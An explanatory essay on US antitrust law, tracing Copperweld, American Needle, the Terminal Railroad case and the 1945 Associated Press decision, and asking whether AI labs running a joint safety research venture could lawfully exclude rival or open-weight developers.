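# When a Joint Venture Must Admit Rivals: The Associated Press Doctrine and AI Safety Research

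## How antitrust law treats competitors who work together and leave others out

Antitrust law protects competition between firms. In the United States, rivals may usually set up a joint venture, a project they run together while staying independent in the rest of their business, and choose their partners. But in a handful of cases over more than a century, courts have ordered the members of a venture to change their membership rule, which sets who may join, who decides, and at what price. The best known is the Supreme Court's 1945 decision on the Associated Press, a news agency that newspapers ran jointly.

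The companies that build the most advanced AI models ("labs") now have a version of the same problem. They compete hard but also have reasons to pool their work on testing models and making them safe. No court has decided whether labs that formed a joint venture for safety research could keep out a smaller lab, a foreign one, or a developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The nearest guidance comes from cases about railways, newspapers and credit cards.

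According to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), such a venture could include joint tests for dangerous behavior, attacks on one another's models to expose weaknesses, reports of incidents and near misses, methods for making models behave as intended, computing power and technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated publicly released models in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A lab outside the group would have to write its own tests and might hear of other labs' failures late or never. It could also miss out on the data, specialized talent and scarce computing resources that PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists among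 the benefits of AI collaborations. The lab might also lose sales, however good its own safety work was, if customers or regulators came to treat the venture's tests as the mark of a safe model, though this is conjecture.

### Agreements and single firms

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust statute, and its first two sections contain its central prohibitions. Section 1 outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw much of commerce, and courts have long read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Section 2 makes it an offense to monopolize a market, to attempt to, or to conspire with others to do so. A firm commits monopolization if it gains, keeps or extends a monopoly through improper conduct, but not if it merely has a monopoly or wins one with a better product.

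When one firm decides by itself not to supply or cooperate with a rival (a unilateral refusal to deal), the rival can sue only under section 2 and must show monopolization or a real threat of it. When several firms agree not to deal with another firm, or to deal with it only on worse terms (a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott), section 1 applies, and nobody has to prove that a monopoly is threatened.

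In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why antitrust law treats agreements between firms more strictly than the conduct of a single firm. Hard competition by a single firm often looks like a restraint of trade, because an efficient firm takes customers from an inefficient one. If judges examined every such move for reasonableness, firms would compete less aggressively. An agreement is different because firms that used to decide separately now decide together. The market loses some of its "independent centers of decisionmaking", and more economic power is used toward the same end. The Court admitted that this distinction leaves a gap, since one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together, yet it is not liable unless it threatens to monopolize. On this reasoning, a lab that builds safety tests alone and keeps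 them to itself faces much less antitrust risk than three labs that build the same tests together and refuse to share them with a fourth.

*Copperweld* shows how much money can depend on this distinction. David Grohne, who had once run a steel-tubing business called Regal, set up a company to compete with it. Copperweld, Regal's new owner, sent a warning letter to the manufacturer that had agreed to supply Grohne's mill. The manufacturer backed out, and Grohne's company opened nine months later than it could have. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired in violation of section 1 and awarded about $2.5 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $7.5 million. The Supreme Court reversed despite the delay to Grohne's company. Because Regal was Copperweld's wholly owned subsidiary and the two had a single set of interests, they could not conspire with each other under section 1.

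### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts condemn some agreements without proof of their actual effects because such agreements are so reliably harmful. This is the per se rule, and the standard examples are competitors fixing prices or dividing up markets. *NFL, Member Teams Not a "Single Entity" Immune to Prosecution* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) also lists boycotts. This needs qualifying when a joint venture turns an applicant away, because courts examine most joint venture restrictions more fully. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court said judges should apply the per se rule only after "considerable experience" with a type of restraint, when they can predict that it would be found unlawful in almost every case. Judges have no experience with safety research ventures, so per se condemnation seems unlikely unless the venture turned out to be a cover for something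 like price fixing.

Everything else falls under the rule of reason, a case-by-case test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al.* (2018), described three steps, and some lower courts add a fourth:

1. The plaintiff proves that the restraint substantially harms competition, to the cost of consumers, in a relevant market.
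2. The defendants then have to show a procompetitive reason for the restraint, such as a better or cheaper product.
3. If they can, the plaintiff has to show that the defendants could reasonably get the same benefit by means less harmful to competition.
4. The court balances whatever harm and benefit remain.

A group of professors who filed a brief in *Alston* counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, and in 809 of them (90%) the plaintiff lost at the first step for failing to show a substantial harm to competition. Showing that the plaintiff itself lost business isn't enough. A plaintiff can prove harm to competition directly, with evidence that prices rose or that output or quality fell, or indirectly, by proving that the defendants have market power and adding some evidence that the restraint harms competition.

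Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. Plaintiffs often infer it from a large market share combined with barriers that keep new firms out. To define the market, many courts start with a narrow group of products and ask whether a single firm controlling all of them could profitably impose a small, lasting price rise. If too many buyers would switch to something else, the court widens the group and repeats the test. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Appeals Court Holds That Apple's "Walled Garden" Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust Law* (2023) that section 2 sets a higher bar, monopoly power, for which lower courts have tended to require a share above 70%. So a venture whose members together held half of a market might well have market power under section 1 but be far from monopoly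 power under section 2.

Small ventures face little antitrust risk. *Alston* gives the example of a venture of moving companies with roughly 5 to 6% of its market. If it had cut back its services, other firms would have taken over the business. A plaintiff can sometimes proceed without a precise market definition. The U.S. Supreme Court required one in *American Express* because the challenged terms were between a card company and its merchants, which are firms at different levels of distribution. It acknowledged that it had been less exacting about agreements between competitors, and a membership rule written by rival labs would be such an agreement.

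*Alston* also shows what happens when a case does get through. The NCAA, which governs much of American college sport, had its member colleges cap what athletes could receive. The harm was barely in dispute, because the athletes had nowhere else to sell their labor. In its defense, the NCAA argued that the public values amateur sport as distinct from professional sport. The trial judge found the evidence thin but accepted that limits on pay unrelated to education might help preserve that distinction. The judge left those limits in place but struck down the caps on education-related benefits, such as tutoring and graduate scholarships, because nobody would confuse these with a professional's salary. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It added that defendants need not choose the *least* restrictive means, because a skilled lawyer can nearly always imagine something milder, so the alternative has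 to be substantially less restrictive.

A restraint must be justified by its benefits to competition. The Court recalled in *Alston* that it had once refused to consider whether a boycott by criminal defense lawyers, who wanted higher fees for court appointments, served some greater social good. It said that industries that think they deserve special treatment should make that argument to Congress. Labs that excluded a rival therefore could not defend the exclusion just by claiming that it makes the world safer. They would need to show something closer to a commercial benefit, for example that the venture produces tests or safer models that customers value, and that it could not do so as well if it were open to rivals.

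Safety can pass that test if it is part of what customers are buying. Epic Games, the maker of the videogame *Fortnite*, sued Apple over the rule that iPhone apps must come through Apple's own store. Apple argued that its review of apps protected users' security and privacy, and the courts accepted this as a procompetitive reason. Epic proposed that Apple allow outside apps with a warning label, but it failed to show that labels would protect users as well as Apple's restrictions did. The appeals court doubted that the fourth step, balancing, was of much use, but considered itself bound by precedent to take it. It thought that a brief confirmation of the result would usually be enough, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Apple is a single firm setting terms for developers, so the case is only loosely comparable to one involving a group of rivals. Still, it suggests that a security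 justification can win when the plaintiff has no equally good alternative.

### Why forming a company does not settle the matter

Labs might try to avoid section 1 altogether by incorporating the venture and giving it its own staff and board. They could then argue that the venture acts as a single company when it rejects an applicant, much as Copperweld and Regal counted as one.

The National Football League made this argument in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Its teams had formed a company, NFL Properties, in 1963 to license their logos. For years it licensed several hat makers, including American Needle. In 2000 the teams authorized it to grant an exclusive license, which went to Reebok, and American Needle sued under section 1. Two lower courts sided with the league, reasoning that the teams acted as a single source of economic power. The Supreme Court unanimously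 disagreed. It looked at how the teams actually operate and concluded that they are separate businesses with separate interests. The New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts, for example, are two possible suppliers of valuable trademarks to a hat maker. A corporation that competitors control can still be "a vehicle for ongoing concerted activity", in the opinion's words as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

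A good reason for cooperating did not change this. The league's interest in keeping its teams evenly matched might justify many joint decisions, but that interest bears on whether an agreement is reasonable, and the Court was deciding only whether there was an agreement. The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, most likely under the rule of reason. If rival labs controlled the board of a safety company, the board's decision to refuse an applicant would very probably count as an agreement among the labs too.

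The law firm Pillsbury reads the opinion as accepting that some of a joint venture's acts may count as the conduct of a single firm, though the category is unclear and may be narrow. The government had proposed a test that would exempt members from section 1 if they had "effectively merged" the relevant part of their operations and the restraint did not significantly affect competition outside that part. The Court found no need to adopt the test. Even if it had, labs that kept building rival models and kept their own safety teams would have trouble meeting it.

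### A vote, a purchase or a license

"Letting a rival in" can mean several things. American Needle wanted a license to put football teams' logos on hats, not ownership of a team. A company shut out of a safety research venture might want a vote on what the venture tests, what counts as passing, and who else may join. It might only want to pay the venture to test its model and report the results. Or it might want a license to the venture's methods, software and test questions so that its own staff could use them.

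The right form of access depends on the harm. If a lab is losing customers because it lacks a test report, letting it buy one at a fair price would fix that, and it wouldn't need a vote. If the members have written the tests to favor their own models, buying the report only makes things worse, and the outsider has a much better case for a vote. A license would suit a lab with strong researchers of its own, but it is riskier for the members, who can stop selling a service but can't take back what a licensee has learned. The choice also matters at the third step of the rule of reason, because selling test reports to a rival while denying it a vote is an obvious, less restrictive alternative to shutting it out completely.

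### Who can sue and what they can win

The Department of Justice can prosecute violations of section 1 as crimes. FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* lists maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for per se offenses. The government is more likely to challenge a disputed membership rule with a civil suit for an injunction, a court order to stop or change the practice. States can also sue, and several joined the federal government's suit against American Express.

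It is hard to guess whether federal enforcers would bring a case against the labs, but they have not been especially sympathetic. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow down development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Those remarks were about a slowdown, but the complaint about moat-digging would apply at least as well to a group that shuts out rivals.

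An excluded lab can sue without waiting for the government. If an antitrust violation has injured its business, it can seek treble damages, which are three times its proven loss, plus attorney's fees. For qualifying research ventures, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) reduces this to actual damages. The lab can also ask for an injunction, which is what the college athletes won in *Alston*. An injunction matters more to a lab that wants access more than money, but it is also the remedy judges are most hesitant about. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in *Alston* that judges make poor "central planners" and should be wary of setting prices and other terms of dealing. A court may be much more willing to strike down a rule that keeps a rival out than to write the terms on which the rival comes in.

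## The St. Louis railway terminals case of 1912 (Terminal Railroad)

In the early twentieth century, fourteen railroads jointly owned every practical way of getting a train across the Mississippi at St. Louis. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered them to let any other railroad join. Lawyers often cite the decision as the origin of the essential facility idea. An essential facility is something that one firm or group controls and that rivals need to compete but cannot reasonably duplicate.

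### How fourteen railroads came to own the crossing

Twenty-four railroad lines reached St. Louis, and none passed through it. About half ended on the Illinois side of the river. The others came from the west and north and ended in the city or at its edge. Because the river was so wide, a bridge cost too much for each railroad to build its own. The city stood on steep hills on the Missouri side, and the western lines came in through one narrow valley that was already nearly full. Any railroad could use the bridges for the same toll, but its trains could reach them only over connecting tracks owned by separate terminal companies.

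In 1889 the financier Jay Gould, who controlled two railroads, joined with four other railroads to set up the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis. It took control of the Eads Bridge, then the city's only railroad bridge, along with the tunnel, the main station and the connecting tracks. That left two competing systems. The Wiggins Ferry Company carried railroad cars across by boat and had yards on both banks. The Merchants' Bridge opened in 1890 with its own connecting lines. Congress had authorized the bridge on the condition that no shareholder in another bridge company could own stock in it, but it later dropped this rule, and the Association soon controlled the Merchants' Bridge too.

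The Association acquired the ferry company last. The Rock Island railroad, which wanted its own way into the city, tried to buy the company, and the Association bid against it. The Court's opinion dates this to 1892, but Reiffen and Kleit (1989), in *Terminal Railroad Revisited*, date it to 1902 based on the briefs and the trial record. They found that the Association ended up with 9,500 of the 10,000 shares at an average of about $782 each, when the government valued a share at $300. The bidding ended with an agreement that made the Rock Island a joint owner of the Association and had it hand over its ferry shares at cost. The Association also bought two smaller ferry connections, one of which then closed.

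By the time the government sued in 1905, fourteen railroads owned the Association and other railroads only used it. Each owner appointed one director, and admitting a new owner required the directors' unanimous consent, so each owner had a veto. A new owner also had to pay whatever price the directors set. The owners had promised to send all their river-crossing traffic through the Association forever. Together they controlled about a third of the country's railroad mileage, so a new bridge would have struggled to find customers. Other railroads apparently paid the same charges as the owners, but the contracts gave them no right to equal charges.

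### Why this combination was unlawful

Four trial judges split evenly, which meant that the government lost. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none.

The Court started from the view that shared terminals are usually a good thing. If every railroad had to build its own stations and yards in a large city, only the strongest could afford to enter, and their tracks would cut up the city. Ordinarily, the Court said, several railroads could combine to own a terminal for their exclusive use, and could set terms for admitting others or refuse to admit them. An outsider that disliked the terms could build its own terminal. So neither joint ownership nor exclusion was unlawful in itself.

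An outside railroad couldn't build its own terminal system at St. Louis. The Association's lawyers admitted in their brief that "the cost to any one company is prohibitive." They meant this as a defense of having a single system, but the Court saw it as the main problem. If every railroad has to use one system, whoever controls that system controls its rivals' access to the city. Before the acquisitions, a railroad that got poor terms from one of the three systems could try the other two.

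Even a single system would have been lawful if the Association had been the "impartial agent" of every railroad that had to use it. But only fourteen railroads had votes. The Court accepted that these owners might not have used their full power, but it still ruled against them because outsiders had access only as long as the owners allowed it. By this reasoning, a safety research venture could be at legal risk before it turned anyone away, if outsiders had no practical alternative and its members could exclude them at will.

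The Court also pointed to practices that hurt the city's trade. The Association imposed an extra charge, known as the "arbitrary," on freight that crossed the river from places within about 100 miles. It exempted freight from East St. Louis, on the Illinois side, which put St. Louis manufacturers at a disadvantage to those across the river. It also had freight billed as far as East St. Louis and then billed again for the rest of the trip. The Court found that the combination violated section 1 of the Sherman Act and was an attempt to monopolize under section 2.

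### The order to admit

The government wanted the Association broken up. The Court preferred to keep the advantages of a unified system if it could, and gave the railroads 90 days to submit a new contract with these terms:

1. Any existing or future railroad could become a joint owner, on reasonable terms that gave it the same benefits and burdens as the existing owners.
2. A railroad that did not want to be an owner could use the terminals at a cost as close as possible to what the owners paid.
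3. The owners were free to use other crossings.
4. The Association would stop the double billing at East St. Louis.
5. It would also drop the arbitrary, unless it charged similar freight from farther away in the same way.
6. An applicant that could not agree terms with the owners could take the dispute to the district court.
7. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, would keep its power over rates.

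If the railroads failed to agree on such a contract, the court would split the Association back into three systems and forbid the owners to recombine them.

In 1914, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri issued the resulting decree in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis*, which removed the veto and added the right to join. The decree also let the court admit an applicant while a dispute was pending, if the applicant put up security. Otherwise, the owners could have kept a rival out for years by arguing about the price. The decree is a possible model for admitting latecomers to a safety venture, though it left the price to negotiation.

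### The 1915 decision and the life of the decree

Both sides appealed. The government argued that the Association had forfeited its chance to reform, because the 1912 order required "the parties" to agree on a new contract and nobody had asked the government, which was a party to the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1915). It read "the parties" to mean the railroads, since otherwise the government could have blocked any reform by refusing to sign.

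The government also wanted the decree to fix future charges so that freight from the 100-mile zone would cross the river free. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because rates were for the Commission to decide. It said it had mentioned the arbitrary in 1912 only to avoid seeming to approve the charge. The ruling considerably weakened the fifth term.

The Court's only change to the 1914 decree favored the Association by letting it carry freight that started and ended on its own lines. The decree had confined the Association to terminal work in a narrow sense, but its tracks covered 75 to 100 square miles, and local factories relied on it to move goods between points on them. A brick company and more than fifty other businesses protested that they would suffer serious losses. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri added the change to the decree in 1917 and made no others,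 leaving the duty to admit new owners as it was.

Equal ownership did not end the railroads' disputes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terminal Ass of St Louis v. United States* (1924), the western railroads complained in 1920 that the eastern ones dominated the board and made them pay the transfer charges on through freight. The district court agreed, held the eastern lines and the Association in contempt, and ordered repayments going back to 1914. On appeal, the Supreme Court read the original decree as leaving open who should pay these charges, and said that disputes over whether rates were reasonable should generally go to the Commission first. A newcomer whose interests differ from the majority's may therefore gain less from a board seat than it expects.

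The decree stayed in force for more than a century, until the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri terminated it along with other old judgments (*Order Terminating Final Judgments*, 2020). The Justice Department had requested this in a motion, *United States v. M. J. Elliott* (2019), citing the decree's age and changes in the market and in railroad regulation. The 1912 decision remains a precedent.

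### Did the owners shut anyone out?

Reiffen and Kleit, economists at the Federal Trade Commission, found no sign that the owners denied other railroads access to the terminals or charged them more, although later writers often describe the case that way. The government complained that the Association compelled other railroads to use its property, not that it turned any away. One of the government's own witnesses, a former general manager of the Association, testified that the terminals were open to every railroad on exactly the same terms.

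Economic theory suggests why. Every carload bound across the river needed one crossing, and a railroad could not substitute anything else for it. The owner of the crossing can then collect the whole monopoly profit through the toll, so turning away a railroad that is willing to pay would only lose it a customer.

The pricing fits this account, because the Association charged extra where its customers had no good alternative. The arbitrary was 2 cents per hundred pounds on freight moving between St. Louis and places to the east. It did not apply to freight passing through the city, which could easily have crossed a bridge elsewhere, or to freight to and from the southern states, which had a rival route over the bridge at Memphis. Coal buyers were the clearest example of customers without an alternative, since more than 70% of the coal that St. Louis used in 1907 came from within 30 miles of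 East St. Louis. The evidence on profits is weaker. They rose from 4.5% of revenue in the mid-1890s to 19.5% in 1906-09, after the ferry purchase, but then fell to 8.3%, and Reiffen and Kleit warn that accounting profits are a poor guide to monopoly profits.

They conclude that this was a plain horizontal monopoly, in which competing river crossings came under one owner that then charged monopoly prices. On this view, the veto mattered little, because another owner would have taken a share of the profits without lowering tolls. They also doubt that the owners' promise to use only the Association kept new bridges out, because several railroads had made no such promise and nobody complained of being blocked. Only dissolution, which the Court kept in reserve, would have dealt with the monopoly. If they are right, *Terminal Railroad* is good authority for undoing a merger but not for making a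 group share something it built itself.

Reiffen and Kleit seem to be right about the facts. But the Court objected to the owners' power to shut railroads out of the terminals, without claiming that they had used it. It also objected to their having bought the ferry company to stop the Rock Island from using it as an independent entrance. The economic argument also has an exception, which Reiffen and Kleit acknowledge. If regulation prevents a monopolist from charging the monopoly price, it may refuse to supply rivals so that it can make its profit in the market where it competes with them. A safety research venture that charged only its costs would have a similar incentive. Its members would earn nothing from selling a test report to a rival, and might gain a good deal if the rival had to sell its models without one.

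### A case about keeping the benefits of sharing

In 1911, a year before *Terminal Railroad*, the Supreme Court had upheld the breakup of Standard Oil. Splitting up the Association would have been easier than most breakups, because its three systems had run separately before. The Court chose not to, and Maurer and Scotchmer (2014) argue in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* that its reason is the forgotten point of the case. A single system was cheaper and gave better service, and a breakup would have lost both advantages.

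Their main evidence is the Court's reliance on Albert Perkins, a railroad engineer who advised a city commission on the terminals. Perkins was the defendants' best witness for a unified system, but he also testified that every railroad using the system should be a joint owner and that it should not be run for profit. Admission on equal terms let the Court preserve the savings from a unified system while limiting the owners' power.

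Equal terms are not enough, as Maurer and Scotchmer point out. An association could charge every railroad, including its owners, the same monopoly price. The owners would get their money back as dividends, and shippers would pay more. So fees must also be limited to the facility's costs. The Association's contracts already provided for this, and it had never paid a dividend, though the Court did not emphasize this.

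The way members split the costs also affects competition. If each pays an equal share of the annual cost, a railroad owes the same amount however much business it wins, so the charge doesn't discourage it from cutting its rates. But a small railroad may be unable to afford an equal share. Members can instead pay in proportion to revenue, but this weakens price competition. Suppose five railroads each have $10 million in revenue and share a cost of $10 million, so that each pays $2 million. If one cuts its rates and raises its revenue to $12 million, while total revenue rises to $51 million, its bill rises to about $2.35 million. The increase takes roughly a sixth of its added revenue. Sharing costs by volume of freight discourages price cuts even more, at least when the railroads are alike.

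Maurer and Scotchmer would have courts order sharing when three conditions are met. Sharing must improve products or lower the industry's costs without raising the owner's costs or restricting its output. It must be possible to arrange the sharing so that consumers gain and firms still have a reason to invest. The owner must also have refused to share. They would exempt facilities that rivals could feasibly duplicate. They also think intellectual property will usually fail the test, because courts can't easily work out how much reward an inventor needs.

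This reading makes the case a much broader precedent. It could cover a facility that a group built from scratch, without buying up competitors, so an excluded lab would prefer it. But the limits would hurt a lab that could write its own tests, or one that wanted to license the venture's methods rather than get a test report. The cost rule is also hard to enforce. Reiffen and Kleit found that the Association paid two of its founding railroads $550,000 a year, over a quarter of its revenue, to use tracks and a tunnel. They could not tell whether this was a fair rent or a way of passing profits to the two railroads. A venture that buys computing power from its own members could raise the same suspicion.

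Maurer and Scotchmer explain the remedy better than they explain the violation. The Court declined to break up the unified system because of its benefits. The system was unlawful because some of the railroads had taken control of every route that all of them needed. The Court never held that firms must share a facility merely because sharing would be efficient, and its remarks about ordinary terminals suggest that they need not. The case is therefore strongest as a precedent for forced admission when a group has bought up all the alternatives. Labs that wrote new safety tests together and left outsiders free to write their own would look more like the owners of an ordinary terminal, unless customers or regulators came to accept no other tests.

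## The Associated Press case of 1945

Labs that set up a safety research venture would be building something new, as the newspapers that ran the Associated Press (AP) did when they built their news service. This makes the AP case closer to the labs' situation than the railroad case, in which the St. Louis railroads had bought up every crossing that their rivals could use. Two other large services competed with AP, and some very successful papers did without it. Even so, in *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), five of the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part found AP's membership rules unlawful.

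### How the cooperative worked

AP was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. The members paid its costs through regular charges called assessments, and it made no profit. It had its own reporters around the world and passed each member's local news on to the others. The district court found that it was not practical for any newspaper to collect the world's news by itself.

Four of AP's rules mattered in the lawsuit:

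1. AP supplied its news only to members.
2. Regular members had to give AP the "spontaneous" news of their districts, such as a train wreck or a tornado, and could not give it to anyone outside AP. The rule did not cover stories that a paper had found through its own enterprise.
3. The directors could admit a newspaper free of charge if it would not compete with a member in the same city and "field," meaning morning, evening or Sunday papers.
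4. If the newspaper would compete, the directors needed the consent of the members it would compete with. Without that consent, it had to win a majority vote of the members, pay a fee, and give up any exclusive rights to another news or picture service. It also had to get that service for any of those competitors that asked, on the same terms it had itself.

Under the first two rules, an outsider could not buy this news from AP or from any of its regular members. The district court found that 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies (65%) had made these promises, and that these papers had 83% of the circulation. AP could fine, suspend or expel a member that broke the rules, and the member had no right of appeal.

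Members gave up savings to keep their rivals out. Hand explained in the district court's opinion in *United States v. Associated Press* (1943) that AP set a charge for each city and field and divided it equally among the members there. A second morning paper in a city would therefore have halved the first one's bill and given AP another source of local news. Members who objected to a rival presumably valued their advantage over it more than the savings. AP, which made no profit from selling news, seems to fit the exception that Reiffen and Kleit allowed to their argument about the St. Louis terminals.

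AP had relaxed its rules over the years, mostly under legal pressure. It was originally an Illinois company whose members could veto competitors' applications. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1900 that this restrained trade, and AP reorganized in New York, where a four-fifths vote of the members could override an objection. The U.S. Department of Justice began the federal case with its complaint, *United States of America v. The Associated Press* (1942). The complaint lists more than 100 contested applications that went to a vote from 1900 to 1928, of which six succeeded. All four that went to a vote from 1929 to 1941 failed. In 1942, while the Department was investigating, AP reduced the requirement to a simple majority and added the fee.

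### What a rival had to pay

The fee was 10% of all the assessments that members in the applicant's city and field had paid since October 1, 1900. AP would hand the money to those members, and any of them could waive its share.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, put the cost of entry at $1,432,142.73 for a morning paper in New York and $416,631.90 for one in Chicago. The same figures are in the complaint, which dates them to July 1942. At that time the rule also set a minimum payment of three times the current year's assessments, which seems to explain the figures. If so, morning members were paying about $477,000 a year in New York and $139,000 in Chicago. AP dropped the minimum after the government sued. Hand applied the 10% rule alone and got $824,333.82 for New York and $334,250.46 for Chicago, which implies past assessments of about $8.2 million and $3.3 million.

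AP defended the fee as payment for a share of its assets. Hand rejected this defense because a newcomer with no competitor in AP got the same share for nothing, and because AP had not based the fee on what a share was worth. A rough calculation supports the second reason. AP valued its tangible property at a little over $7 million and its goodwill and other intangibles at $12 million. Divided equally among 1,274 members, the total comes to about $15,000 each, so even the lower New York fee was about 55 times a member's share. Hand concluded that AP had designed the fee partly to compensate members for losing their advantage over the newcomer.

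Newspapers would pay a lot for that advantage. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the owners of one member paper had spent more than $300,000 on a second AP membership and left it unused to keep it from their main competitor.

For a safety research venture, the size of a buy-in fee may matter less than how the venture calculates it and who gets the money. The government accepted that AP could charge a newcomer for its share of AP's net assets if the money went to AP, but objected to payments to the newcomer's competitors.

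### The Chicago Sun

Marshall Field launched the *Chicago Sun* in late 1941 as a morning rival to the *Chicago Tribune*, whose publisher, Robert McCormick, was an AP director. The *Sun* could not get AP membership. Field took the matter to the Attorney General in February 1942, and the government sued that August, with McCormick and the Tribune Company among the defendants.

The *Sun* was a strong example of exclusion because it was the only one of the 64 American morning papers selling more than 50,000 copies that was outside AP. It was a weak example of harm, since by July 1942 it was selling 327,000 copies with the help of United Press, the larger of AP's two main competitors. The *New York Daily News* had reached a circulation of 1.2 million before it joined AP. Nobody identified a newspaper that had failed, or had never started, because it lacked AP news.

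### Hand's balancing test

Three judges decided the case without a trial, on facts that AP did not dispute. The government therefore could not rely on AP's past votes against applicants, and the court had to leave open whether United Press was as good as AP or better. Learned Hand wrote the majority opinion, which his cousin Augustus Hand joined, and Thomas Swan dissented.

Hand did not think the by-laws fell into any category that courts condemned automatically, such as price fixing. He accepted that a group may sometimes exclude outsiders even though doing so hurts them, so he weighed the members' interests against the public's.

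AP argued that the new majority vote protected applicants because only a few of the voting members would compete with any one applicant. Hand disagreed because every member knew that its own competitor might apply one day, and that it would then want the other members' support. Even members that didn't compete with an applicant had this reason to vote against it. A safety research venture that let its members vote on applicants would have the same problem, and more of its members would compete with each applicant.

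Hand also accepted that a newspaper could thrive without AP. He did not think this settled the matter, because few monopolies control something rivals absolutely need, and what counts is "the handicap" they can impose. He thought it might be enough that AP was the largest and most popular service and that many in the trade considered it the best. Almost a third of United Press's newspaper customers were also AP members.

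Hand decided the case on the public's interest in getting news from many different sources. He would have found it difficult if AP had made steel or clothes. He reasoned that two agencies' reports of the same event are never the same, because people choose what to include at every stage. AP replied that its news already reached readers in every city where a member paper could block an applicant. Hand answered that each paper also chooses which reports to print, how much of them to print, and under what headlines.

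This reasoning has no obvious limit. A newspaper that hired one brilliant foreign correspondent would also be keeping valuable news from its rivals. Hand declined to say where the limit was because AP was far beyond it.

Swan thought the majority had made AP into a public utility, a business with a legal duty to serve everyone. He pointed out that two newspapers could share a reporter and keep the reports to themselves, and that AP differed only in its size and efficiency. He thought *Terminal Railroad* did not help the government because AP had no monopoly like the one in St. Louis. If size could create a duty to serve everyone, he wanted Congress to decide how large a business had to be.

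### Black's opinion for the Supreme Court

Black reached the same result without weighing the benefits of AP's rules against their harm. He held that the by-laws were unlawful "on their face," regardless of their effect so far, because they were bound to reduce competitors' opportunities to buy and sell news. He considered it irrelevant that AP had not achieved a complete monopoly.

AP's main defense was that its members had created the news reports, and that owners can normally choose whom to share their property with. Black agreed with this in general. But AP's members were independent businesses that had pooled their power and then promised one another not to supply outsiders. When such an agreement helped a newspaper beat a rival, Black attributed its success to the group's collective power rather than the paper's own enterprise. The Court later explained this distinction between agreements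 and single firms in *Copperweld*.

The defendants also argued that withholding AP's reports was legal because a newspaper could do without them. Black rejected this "indispensability" test, saying that it had no basis in the Sherman Act and would leave the statute with no practical effect. He considered it enough that a paper without AP news was "more than likely" to be at a disadvantage. He cited 26 cities where the existing papers held contracts with all three major news services, so a new paper would have to pay its competitors large sums to get any of them. On this reasoning, an excluded lab would not have to prove that it couldn't survive without the venture's tests. However, the Court later limited the circumstances in which it automatically condemns exclusion from a joint venture.

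Black added in a footnote that good motives would not have justified the combination, even if AP had served other purposes besides limiting competition. But he accepted that some smaller arrangements were probably lawful. A reporter could probably agree to work for only one newspaper, and two newspapers in different cities could probably agree to exchange news only with each other, as long as neither agreement was part of a larger plan to hamper competitors.

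Finally, AP argued that a court order would violate the freedom of the press. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes a clash between two ideas of that freedom, one centered on dominant newspapers and the other on readers and smaller papers. Black thought the First Amendment was a reason to apply the antitrust laws, because it assumes that the public benefits from information from many sources. Freedom to publish is protected by the Constitution, he wrote, but "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not." The order did not make anyone print anything, and the only such requirement he found was in AP's own by-laws, which required members to publish some of its news.

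Black's reasoning for finding the by-laws unlawful had only four votes, because Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result on different grounds. Justice William Douglas, one of the four, wrote a separate opinion about how little the Court was deciding.

### The other justices

Douglas stressed that the order required AP to stop discriminating against its members' competitors and to undo the effects of that discrimination, but not to serve every applicant. If AP then stopped admitting new members altogether, that would raise "quite different problems," which he did not resolve. He also left open whether a news agency that did have a monopoly would have to serve everyone equally, as in *Terminal Railroad*.

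Frankfurter agreed with Hand that the role of the press was decisive. He considered AP's restraint unreasonable because democracy depends on a free press. Truth and understanding, he wrote, "are not wares like peanuts or potatoes," so the existence of rival news agencies was irrelevant. If his opinion had been the Court's, the case would be of little use to an AI lab. A lab could argue that the public has a similar interest in knowing which AI models are dangerous, but that is mainly a reason to publish safety findings and would not entitle any particular lab to join a venture. Black, by contrast, treated publishers like businesses that sell food or steel, so his reasoning applies much more easily to other industries.

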